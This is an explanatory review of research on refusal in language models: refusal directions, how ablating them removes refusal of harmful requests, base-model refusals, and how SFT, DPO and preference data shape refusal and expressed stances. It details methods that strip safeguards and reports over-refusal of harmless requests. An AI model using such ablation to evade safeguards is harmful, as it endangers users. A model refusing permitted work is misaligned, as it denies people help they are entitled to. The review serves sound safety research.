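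Results from other models support this explanation. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests refused in this way generally had low harmfulness scores, so lowering the scores further would do little to prevent the refusals. Harmfulness also isn't always enough to cause refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, but in Llama 2 and Qwen2 it had a much weaker effect than adding the refusal direction.

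## Does refusal exist before safety training?

Some base models refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models, and mainly when the prompt presents the request as part of a conversation with an assistant. Researchers disagree about how much of a chat model's refusal mechanism already exists in its base model. The evidence suggests that post-training builds on something the base model has learned. But post-training can change the mechanism so much that a refusal direction estimated in the base model has little effect on the chat model.

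### One direction for refusal in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's message and the model's answer. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a small validation set while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

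The chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Ablating the chosen direction lowered the refusal rate in every model, including from 95 percent to 1 percent in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

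Later work suggests the result doesn't hold for every chat model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that ablating such a direction lowered refusal in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates separate directions for different categories of refusal and compares the styles of refusal they produce. A study that moves a direction between models therefore needs to check first that it works in its original model.

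Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the refusal direction exists before a model is trained as an assistant. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four base models and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the corresponding chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing direction rather than creating one.

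This experiment did not test whether the direction affects what a base model does. Arditi and colleagues stated that base models don't refuse, since a base model given a question may continue with another question. They also acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger. If it does, a base model could have the direction without any tendency to refuse.

### Base models that refuse

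In September 2024, a group that included one of Arditi's co-authors found that base models refuse some requests. They gave the JailbreakBench requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the corresponding chat models.

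Each prompt presented a request as the user's turn in a conversation and left the assistant's turn for the model to write. For Qwen, the researchers used the chat model's own format. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the Gemma chat format, so they changed the label for the model's turn to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they used the format of Vicuna, a chat model built on it, but left out Vicuna's opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, which could itself have encouraged refusals.

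Critics objected that the base model is only predicting how a transcript would continue, and an assistant would plausibly decline a harmful request. If the speaker were labeled "henchman" instead of "assistant", the model would probably predict a less scrupulous answer.

This objection explains the refusals, but to predict them the model must still have learned that assistants decline certain requests, and it must recognise those requests. The objection does limit what we can conclude from the 48 percent figure, which measures only how the model continues one kind of transcript. The researchers also warned that small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's answers.

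Another problem with the scoring method is that "I can't" may express inability rather than unwillingness. Many of LLaMA 1's refusals were statements that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to help. If a model gives such answers to every request, they aren't evidence that it is responding to harm.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with a similar list of phrases and a plain user-and-assistant format. The base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests and only 1 percent of harmless ones. In that model, at least, most refusals depended on what the request was about.

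### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Base models might refuse because their pretraining text contains answers from ChatGPT and similar assistants. The September 2024 researchers tested this with LLaMA 1, whose web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests.

In an informal test of Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, a similar format produced refusals to 13 percent of harmful requests. Adding Vicuna's description of a polite assistant raised this to 100 percent, so the rate depends heavily on the prompt. Many of the refusals were claims of inability, and the model often wrote nonsense. Together with the LLaMA 1 result, the test suggests that a model can learn to predict refusals from ordinary text, in which people often decline requests.

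LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. Many refusals from the newer base models, Qwen and Gemma, already sounded like a chat model's. Chatbot text in newer pretraining data could explain the difference between the base models, but so could LLaMA 1's lower capability, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

Developers of newer base models have also shaped the pretraining data in other ways. Qwen2's pretraining data includes instructions with answers, as well as text written by earlier Qwen models, and critics suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe text, which may have removed examples of people complying with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds dialogues in which an assistant refuses. Some base models may therefore have learned from examples of safe behaviour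 before any post-training.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often typical chatbot phrases occur in training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training text, which has 383 billion tokens by the study's count. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, a collection similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. That is roughly 730 occurrences in all of Dolma and 1,700 in an SFT dataset about 4,000 times smaller.

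These counts show that one chatbot formula is rare in pretraining data, but they don't show that refusals in general are rare. People were writing refusals that don't mention AI, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", long before chatbots existed.

Šekrst also found that the base version of OLMo 2 1B could write as an AI but rarely did so by default. Of the 765 continuations in which it spoke as an AI in the first person, 74 percent came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When a prompt asked it a question directly, it spoke as an AI in only 0.8 percent of continuations. This fits the view that when a base model refuses, it is writing as a character suggested by the prompt.

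The format also affects post-trained models. The finished OLMo 2 1B Instruct model used first-person AI language in 34 percent of its answers with the chat format and 5 percent without it. Comparing a base model given plain text with a chat model given its usual format can therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

### Does the refusal direction carry over?

In the September 2024 study, researchers also estimated refusal directions in the base and chat models and applied them to the base models. Adding a direction from either version made the base models refuse over 88 percent of harmful requests and many harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these base models already used.

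Du and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that post-training changes the refusal direction. They estimated each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and tested it on 100 prompts of each kind. But they tested transfer the other way, from the base model to the chat model.

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the chat model's direction lowered the chat model's refusal of harmful requests from 98 percent to 0, while ablating the base model's direction lowered it only to 87 percent. Adding the chat model's direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 2 to 75 percent, while adding the base model's direction raised it to 9 percent.

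In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, by contrast, ablating the chat model's own direction cut refusal from 85 to 4 percent, and ablating the base direction cut it to 13 percent. The base direction was much less effective at causing refusals. It raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 3 to 27 percent, while the chat model's own direction raised it to 68 percent. Du and colleagues say that neither Qwen's nor Gemma's base direction can successfully change the chat model's behaviour, which seems inconsistent with the Qwen ablation result.

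The apparent conflict comes partly from treating three questions as one: whether a base model expresses the chat model's refusal direction without using it, whether that direction can steer the base model, and whether a direction estimated in the base model controls the chat model. The table gives the answers for each model.

| Base model | Does it express the chat model's direction? | Can the chat model's direction steer it? | Can its own direction control the chat model? |
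|---|---|---|---|
| Four models tested by Arditi and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | Not measured | Yes, by adding and by ablating | Barely: ablation 98% → 87%; addition 2% → 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Not measured | Yes, by adding and by ablating | Partly: ablation 85% → 13%; addition 3% → 27% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Not measured | By adding, but not by ablating | Not by ablating |
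| Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's Instruct model | Not measured | Not reported | Barely: ablation 98% → 95%; addition 0% → 8% |

In the last column, the ablation figures give refusal of harmful requests and the addition figures give refusal of harmless ones.

Two hypothetical models, a base model and a chat model, show how these answers can differ. Each activation is a pair of numbers. The base model refuses when the first number exceeds 1, and the chat model refuses when the sum exceeds 3. Harmless requests produce (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests produce (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 4) in the chat model. Because the harmless activations are zero, the harmful activations are also the two models' refusal directions.

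The base model's activation for a harmful request has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the chat direction, so the base model partly expresses that direction. Adding the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (2, 4), and the model refuses because the first coordinate, 2, exceeds the threshold of 1. Adding the base direction to a harmless request in the chat model gives (2, 0), and the model answers because the coordinates sum to only 2. Ablating the base direction from a harmful request in the chat model leaves (0, 4), and the model still refuses. In this example, post-training kept the old signal and added a stronger one.

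Adding and ablating the same direction can also have different effects on refusal. In the invented base model, adding the chat direction can make the model refuse, but ablating it from a harmful request leaves (1.6, −0.8), so the model still refuses. LLaMA 1 behaved like this. The real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

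### How strong is the evidence for a change?

Gemma provides the best evidence that post-training changed the mechanism. The base model's direction failed in the chat model, although Du and colleagues estimated both models' directions at the same layer and token position, and the chat model's own direction worked almost perfectly. The September 2024 researchers had also found that the base model's refusals depended on such a direction. The method alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

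The Llama 3.1 result is harder to interpret because the base model's direction had little effect on refusal even in the base model, where ablating it lowered refusals only from 21 to 17 percent. This may be because the direction was computed from an average over all the harmful prompts, most of which the base model answered. Averaging over only the refused requests might give a direction that transfers better.

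Du and colleagues also report a very low cosine similarity between the direction in the Llama base model and the directions in its post-trained versions. They chose the most effective token position for each version separately, and both the positions and the prompt formats differed. Some of the dissimilarity could come from these differences rather than from training.

Adding the base direction to the SFT model from *Tulu 3*, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 8 percent for Meta's Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model unusually prone to refuse and that DPO then reduces this tendency. But Meta did not build its Instruct model from the Tulu checkpoint, so the difference could equally come from the two developers' data, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO.

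Ai2's base models also seem to differ. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds little refusal and no working refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 2 1B. In Olmo 3 7B, harmfulness directions from late pretraining could modestly steer the finished Instruct model's refusals, which suggests that some of what refusal depends on existed by late pretraining.

The results partly support both sides. Gemma and Qwen had a mechanism for refusal before post-training, and the chat models' directions still acted on it. Post-training made refusal far more frequent and, at least in Gemma, made it depend largely on something the base direction doesn't capture. How much a base model contributes probably varies with its data and capability, but five individually tested models are too few to separate those influences.

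### When do the first refusals appear?

No published study seems to show when refusals first appear during pretraining. All the experiments on refusal in base models tested only the finished model, so the behaviour could have arisen at any point before post-training, including during midtraining where there was one.

The closest evidence from across training checkpoints concerns how models describe themselves. Šekrst tested 32 checkpoints of the OLMo 2 1B base model on the same 40 items. First-person AI language was absent at initialization and after 1 billion tokens, appeared by 147 billion, and stayed at a low level for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens. In Pythia-410M, only 62 of 42,500 continuations from 34 checkpoints contained such language, and on inspection all 62 were accidental.

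These dates don't establish when models first refuse. A model may predict that a shopkeeper will decline to sell someone a weapon long before it can write as an AI. The Pythia 12B check also suggests that models can refuse without having read chatbot text.

To find out when refusal first appears, researchers would need to give the same harmful and harmless requests to many pretraining checkpoints in a fixed conversation format. Changing the label for the speaker who answers would show how much refusal depends on the word "assistant". The harmless requests would help distinguish refusal from incoherence, which is a serious problem at early checkpoints. Researchers could also run the test on both Pythia and OLMo to compare training data with and without chatbot text, although the two model families differ in other ways.

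## How does refusal change from one post-training stage to the next?

In OLMo 2 1B, refusal changes most during SFT. The base model refuses few harmful requests, and the SFT checkpoint refuses nearly every blunt one. The refusal direction barely changes in later stages, but refusal depends on it more. DPO can also make a model answer some requests that its SFT checkpoint refused.

### Five checkpoints of one model

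In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets compared five released versions of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints, a checkpoint from partway through RLVR, and the final Instruct model. For each version he computed difference-in-means directions using 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. He then ablated the direction and measured how far the refusal rate fell.

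The base model refused few of the requests, and ablation made almost no difference. The other four versions refused nearly all of them before ablation. Their refusal directions closely resembled the final model's across layers, but ablation lowered refusal much less in the SFT checkpoint than in the three later ones. Comparing only refusal rates before ablation, or only the angles between directions, would have shown almost no change after SFT.

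It is unclear why the later checkpoints depend more on the direction. Labunets cautions that the checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and optimization histories, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any single stage. He also ablated each direction on the same 60 prompts he used to estimate it, so ablation might be less effective on new prompts. The base model's result doesn't rule out a refusal mechanism that this method misses.

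### Why one direction might carry so much of refusal

Labunets traces part of the concentration to how refusals begin. Refusals in safety datasets often open with the same token, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". His argument starts from the gradient of the loss on that first token.

Let h be the last activation, w_k the output layer's vector for token k, and p_k the probability that the model computes from the token's score, w_k · h. If the training answer begins with token r, the loss on it is

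L = −log p_r = −w_r · h + log Σ_k exp(w_k · h),

leaving out a constant that some models add to each score. The gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k.

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" with the vector (3, 1) and "Sure" with (−1, 1). On one harmful prompt, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.25. The average output vector is (0, 1), so the push towards refusal is (3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0). On another prompt, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, and the push is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), which points the same way. With a real vocabulary, the pushes would not be exactly parallel, because the average varies from prompt to prompt, but every push would still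 contain the vector for "I".

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix M and computes its stable rank,

sr(M) = Σ_i σ_i² / σ_1²,

where σ_1 is the largest of the matrix's singular values σ_i. The numerator equals the total squared length of the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. The pushes (3, 0) and (2, 0) have a total squared length of 13, all along one direction, so their stable rank is 1. For (3, 0) and (0, 3), the total is 18 but no direction accounts for more than 9, so the stable rank is 2.

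Labunets then proves that the stable rank of the training target matrix equals the number of refusals divided by the number that start with the most common first token. The matrix has one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The result follows because every row has length 1 and rows for different first tokens are perpendicular.

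If 80 of 100 refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 100/80 = 1.25. If four openings are equally common, it is 100/25 = 4. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals with the most common opening, so it would still be 1.25 if the other 20 refusals in the first dataset had 20 different openings. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset would therefore change it little.

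The lemma describes the training targets, but the refusal direction is in the model's activations, which training changes only through the weights. To connect the two, Labunets took a tiny training step on one answer at a time, recorded how the activation changed, and then restored the weights. At a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average. Steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

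The changes were also concentrated in about as few directions as refusal itself. Labunets compared the stable rank of the changes with that of the differences between each harmful prompt's activation and the harmless average. Both were about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts. The directions themselves matched less closely. The main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign.

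These tests used the finished Instruct model, which already had a refusal direction. They show what more refusal training would do to that model, and are only indirect evidence of how the direction formed during SFT. The derivation covers only the first token of the answer and the SFT loss, so it cannot explain why refusal depended more on the direction after DPO.

### What varied openings did

Labunets tested the account by training the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. He kept the questions the same but varied whether the refusals opened with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each used about equally often. By the lemma, the stable rank of the target matrix was 1, 4, 8, 10 or 13.3, respectively. He compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions.

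With more openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction lowered refusal less. Labunets also followed two of the models through training. The largest fall in refusal was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

Both models were most vulnerable to ablation for a short period around when refusal first reached its maximum, and the effect shrank as training continued. The length of training can therefore change how much refusal depends on one direction, even when the data stays the same. This is another reason not to attribute the differences between OLMo's released checkpoints to the type of training alone.

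The experiment is better evidence about cause than the stage comparison, because the openings were the only deliberate difference. But it used one small model and 40 harmless questions, and it tested the removal of only one direction. Removing several directions might still stop the model from refusing. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

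Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained chat models to keep refusing after the removal of known refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a direction whose removal stopped the current model from refusing and added it to a list. They then trained the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while removing every direction on the list from its activations. The model could lower this part of the loss only by learning another way to refuse. A second part of the loss kept its predictions on 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's.

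They examined the result most closely in Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 percent. They also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction in each round, so it could go back to using older ones. Removing all ten of that model's directions raised its compliance to 97 percent.

The comparison model also had several directions that, when added, could make it refuse harmless requests. Having several such directions is therefore not enough to make refusal robust. The model must also be able to refuse through one direction when the others are missing.

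Of the ten refusal directions from the ten rounds, the first five were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, but the last five were barely active on either. The model still refused with all ten removed, so something other than these directions must have produced those refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds trained the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions cannot find.

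Llama 3 may be a favourable case, because it was chosen for this analysis after resisting attacks best among the study's five models. The training also reduced compliance on 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 98 to 92 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 100 to 76 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

In this study, each model wrote its own training refusals, and a single model probably opens its refusals in only a few ways. If so, varied openings are not the only way to make refusal less dependent on a single direction. Both studies started from models that had already learned to refuse, so neither shows whether a base model given such training from the start would develop several refusal mechanisms.

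### Does the training objective change the mechanism?

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained separate copies of base models with three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Like DPO, ORPO learns from preferred and rejected answers, but it needs no separate SFT stage.

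The table shows what percentage of 420 harmful prompts each model answered and what percentage of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts it refused. Most of the harmful prompts were disguised to get around safeguards.

| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 6 | 34 / 60 | 7 / 43 | 1 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 / 0 | 31 / 36 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 32 |
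| Qwen3 8B | 33 / 17 | 7 / 62 | 4 / 24 | 4 / 32 |

Ordinary SFT did worst on both measures in all three models. After ordinary SFT, for example, Llama answered a third of the harmful prompts and refused more than half of the harmless ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared the refusal directions. In every model, the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to SFT therefore seems to change the direction more than adding preferences does, which fits the close match between OLMo 2 1B's SFT and DPO directions. This may be partly because a model that reasons first doesn't begin its answer with "I'm sorry", so on Labunets's account its training would push the first activations in a different direction.

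They used activation patching to find which components produce refusal. This method replaces part of a model's computation on one prompt with the same part from another prompt and measures the effect on the output. They examined MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, and attention heads. Components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

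In Llama, the most important component after ordinary SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, it was an MLP block near the output that strongly promoted refusal, with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even across the components tested after both ordinary SFT and ORPO, ranging from 0.24 to 0.47. After SFT with reasoning, they were uneven, and MLP blocks dominated. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

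The same method therefore produced different mechanisms in different models. This seems to conflict with *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a study of why compressing a model's stored values can destroy its refusals. It argues that models range from refusing through one direction to refusing through many, and that a model's place in this range depends on its post-training recipe rather than its architecture. Nguyen and colleagues' results support a role for the recipe, but Llama and Gemma differed after the same SFT, which suggests that the starting model matters too. The two studies also measure how concentrated refusal is in different ways, so they may not conflict directly.

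The comparison between SFT and ORPO is less controlled than the one between the two kinds of SFT. Both SFT versions used the same 20,000 prompts, including 4,000 about safety. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Some of ORPO's advantage in refusing harmful requests could come from that data. Nguyen and colleagues also trained each version directly from the base model, so their results don't show what happens when preference training follows SFT, as it does in the OLMo models.

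### How much refusal falls depends on the test

A training stage can look safe on AdvBench while removing much of the refusal on other prompts. In Labunets's comparison, the refusal rate stayed near its maximum after SFT, but he tested only direct requests from AdvBench. Lu and colleagues found that DPO's effect varied greatly between test sets. In their OLMo 2 1B model trained on ordinary web text at the end of pretraining, DPO lowered refusal by 12 points on AdvBench, 33 on BeaverTails and 52 on the harmful prompts in XSTest, a set designed to test the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

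The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, rather than Ai2's own mixture, so the sizes of these drops don't carry over to the released OLMo models. Refusal also fell when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so training on a task unrelated to safety can evidently weaken refusal too.

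### Tracing lost refusals to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri used 120 harmful requests from real users to measure the loss of refusal in OLMo 2 7B. Each request included the same kind of innocuous detail. The SFT checkpoint almost never answered these requests, while a DPO model trained on the unmodified data gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time. When they removed the detail, both checkpoints refused. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

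They checked the direction used to rank the preference pairs by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations. Harmful answers rose from 0 to 29 percent on requests with the innocuous detail and hardly changed on requests without it. The direction therefore seems to represent this specific behaviour rather than a general willingness to do harm.

In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful or sexually explicit, the preferred answer complied, and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had built the pairs automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. Whenever a compliant answer to a harmful request outscored a refusal, the resulting pair could train the model to comply. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse pattern,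 so the dataset encouraged both compliance and refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri tested the attribution by changing 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the dataset, and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers | Score on school mathematics | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
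| Remove top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| Swap the answers in random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
| Swap the answers in top-ranked pairs | 1.7% | 68.2% | 11.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers far more than removing random pairs did, which is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour. But the rate of harmful answers stayed above the SFT checkpoint's near-zero level, so other pairs, or DPO itself, must also have contributed.

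Swapping the preferred and rejected answers had a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Swapping random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third, so part of the benefit did not depend on finding the right pairs. Both the targeted and random swaps lowered the mathematics score by about four points.

The reported margins of error come from resampling the 120 prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. The random removals give a rough idea of that variation. Removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8, 8.2 and 6.7 percent. The fall to 2.9 percent is well outside this range.

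They also tried removing every pair with an answer from any of four models in the pool. The most effective set of four lowered harmful answers to 1.2 percent. Different ranking methods picked different sets, but removing any of these sets reduced harmful answers to 3.3 percent or less. This suggests that the source of the answers matters, but it doesn't show that any particular four models are the sole cause.

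DPO also raised the mathematics score from 53.8 to 72.5 percent and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 14.4 to 6.8 percent. Removing the top-ranked pairs kept the gain in mathematics and about two-thirds of the reduction in these refusals.

This kind of tracing requires someone to notice a change first. Xiao and Aranguri noticed this one because the requests in a public collection of conversations had a distinctive form. They then developed a way to look for changes without naming them in advance. The method groups both prompts whose answers had changed and preference pairs that pushed in similar directions. One group contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered, alongside pairs that favoured compliance. In their account for Goodfire, they say they do not claim that this grouping alone would have identified the specific behaviour.

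## Which post-training stage sets a model's expressed values?

In the open models researchers have tested, SFT sets most of their expressed values, and preference training on the usual datasets changes them little. But the effect of each stage depends at least as much on the data as on the stage itself. When the preferred and rejected answers take opposite sides on an issue, DPO can replace much of what the model learned in SFT.

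The main evidence comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which follows models through SFT and preference training checkpoint by checkpoint. It measures whether an answer supports an issue, opposes it or stays neutral. These stances are only part of what people mean by values, but they are easier to score than most other parts.

### From answers to stance probabilities

Bhatia and colleagues began with PRISM, a collection that includes 8,100 value-related prompts from people in 75 countries. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped similar questions and chose 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They kept 50 questions per topic, or 550 in all.

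The model under test answers each question. GPT-4o then classifies the answer's stance, given the question, the answer and the topic name. This gives each answer probabilities for support, neutral and oppose that add up to 1. Averaging each probability over a topic's answers gives p_s, the model's probability of expressing stance s on that topic.

Drift magnitude is the change in this probability over a stage of training:

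M_s = p_s(end) − p_s(start).

Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the change has taken place:

η_s = t* / T,

where T is the number of training steps in the stage and t* is the step at which the probability reaches its new level.

Suppose a preference-training run has 900 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. The probability of supporting immigration is 0.20 at the start, 0.45 at step 100, 0.60 at step 200 and 0.70 from step 300 onwards. The drift magnitude is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the drift time is 300/900 = 0.33. Over the same run, the neutral probability falls from 0.70 to 0.25, a magnitude of −0.45, and the oppose probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05, a magnitude of −0.05. The three magnitudes always add up to zero.

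Drift time means little when the magnitude is close to zero, because random variation then determines which step is selected. Several of the published drift times of 1.00 are for changes of 0.00 or 0.01.

### What models learn from ordinary SFT data

Bhatia and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), each on one of two datasets for three passes. WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions with answers, nearly all written by an earlier OpenAI model.

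The models' stances shifted early in SFT, and the direction depended on the dataset. Models trained on WildChat became mostly neutral, while those trained on Alpaca more often supported whatever the question was about. The training data showed the same pattern. GPT-4o labelled 72.3 percent of sampled WildChat examples neutral and 67 percent of sampled Alpaca examples supportive.

Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. Yet the same base models ended up with different stances after training on different data, which is good evidence that developers can unintentionally set a model's stances through SFT data.

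The base model may also contribute to the finished model's values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stances in several training datasets, including those for Ai2's models, and finds that the pretraining and post-training data all lean the same way. Across policy issues, the stances of an OLMo base model correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, and the SFT model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. Because both datasets lean the same way, these correlations cannot show which one gave the finished model its stances. The study also covered few policy issues, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.96 is not meaningful.

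### Why common preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues continued training from the finished SFT models with three algorithms. DPO was one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs. It then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO, like DPO, learns directly from the pairs, but it makes no comparison with the SFT model. Its loss is

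−log σ( β · [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] − γ ),

where ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token of answer y, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win.

The preference data came from two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with 60,908 pairs from each. After training on either one, the models' stances were almost the same as at the end of SFT. DPO changed them slightly more than PPO and SimPO did, and the small changes came early.

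Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the value gap, the difference in stance between the two answers in a pair, measured as the distance between their stance probabilities. If the preferred answer has probabilities of (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) for support, neutral and oppose, and the rejected one has (0.10, 0.70, 0.20), the gap is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. Two answers that take opposite sides with certainty have a gap of 1.41, the largest possible.

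In most pairs in both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and usually differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs rewards the model for these differences and provides little signal to change its stance.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from a Google DeepMind team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with copies that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. Both scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks, so the later training stages were not needed to produce these properties. The comparison did not include models from before SFT, so it cannot separate the contributions of SFT and pretraining. The team does not extend its claim to other model families.

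A developer who knows which stage sets a model's expressed values may still not know which examples to remove. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### When the preferred answer takes the other side

To test whether the data or the algorithms had kept the stances stable, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a wide value gap between the paired answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They then made two versions of the data, marking every supporting answer as preferred in one and every opposing answer as preferred in the other.

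The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose during preference training. Each number is an average over the 11 topics, calculated from the published results for each topic.

| Model and SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
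| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca (see below) | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca (see below) | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

DPO could override SFT. The Llama model trained on WildChat was mostly neutral on abortion before DPO. DPO raised its probability of support by 0.84 with one version of the data and its probability of opposition by 0.90 with the other. The stability seen with UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF was therefore due at least partly to those datasets.

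Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards but only partly instils those it doesn't. They argue that DPO stays close to the SFT model because it measures every change relative to it. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, as support rose by an average of 0.44 and opposition by 0.23. In the Llama model, however, opposition rose slightly more than support. The averages don't show whether the conclusion is right, because a stance that is already common has less room to rise.

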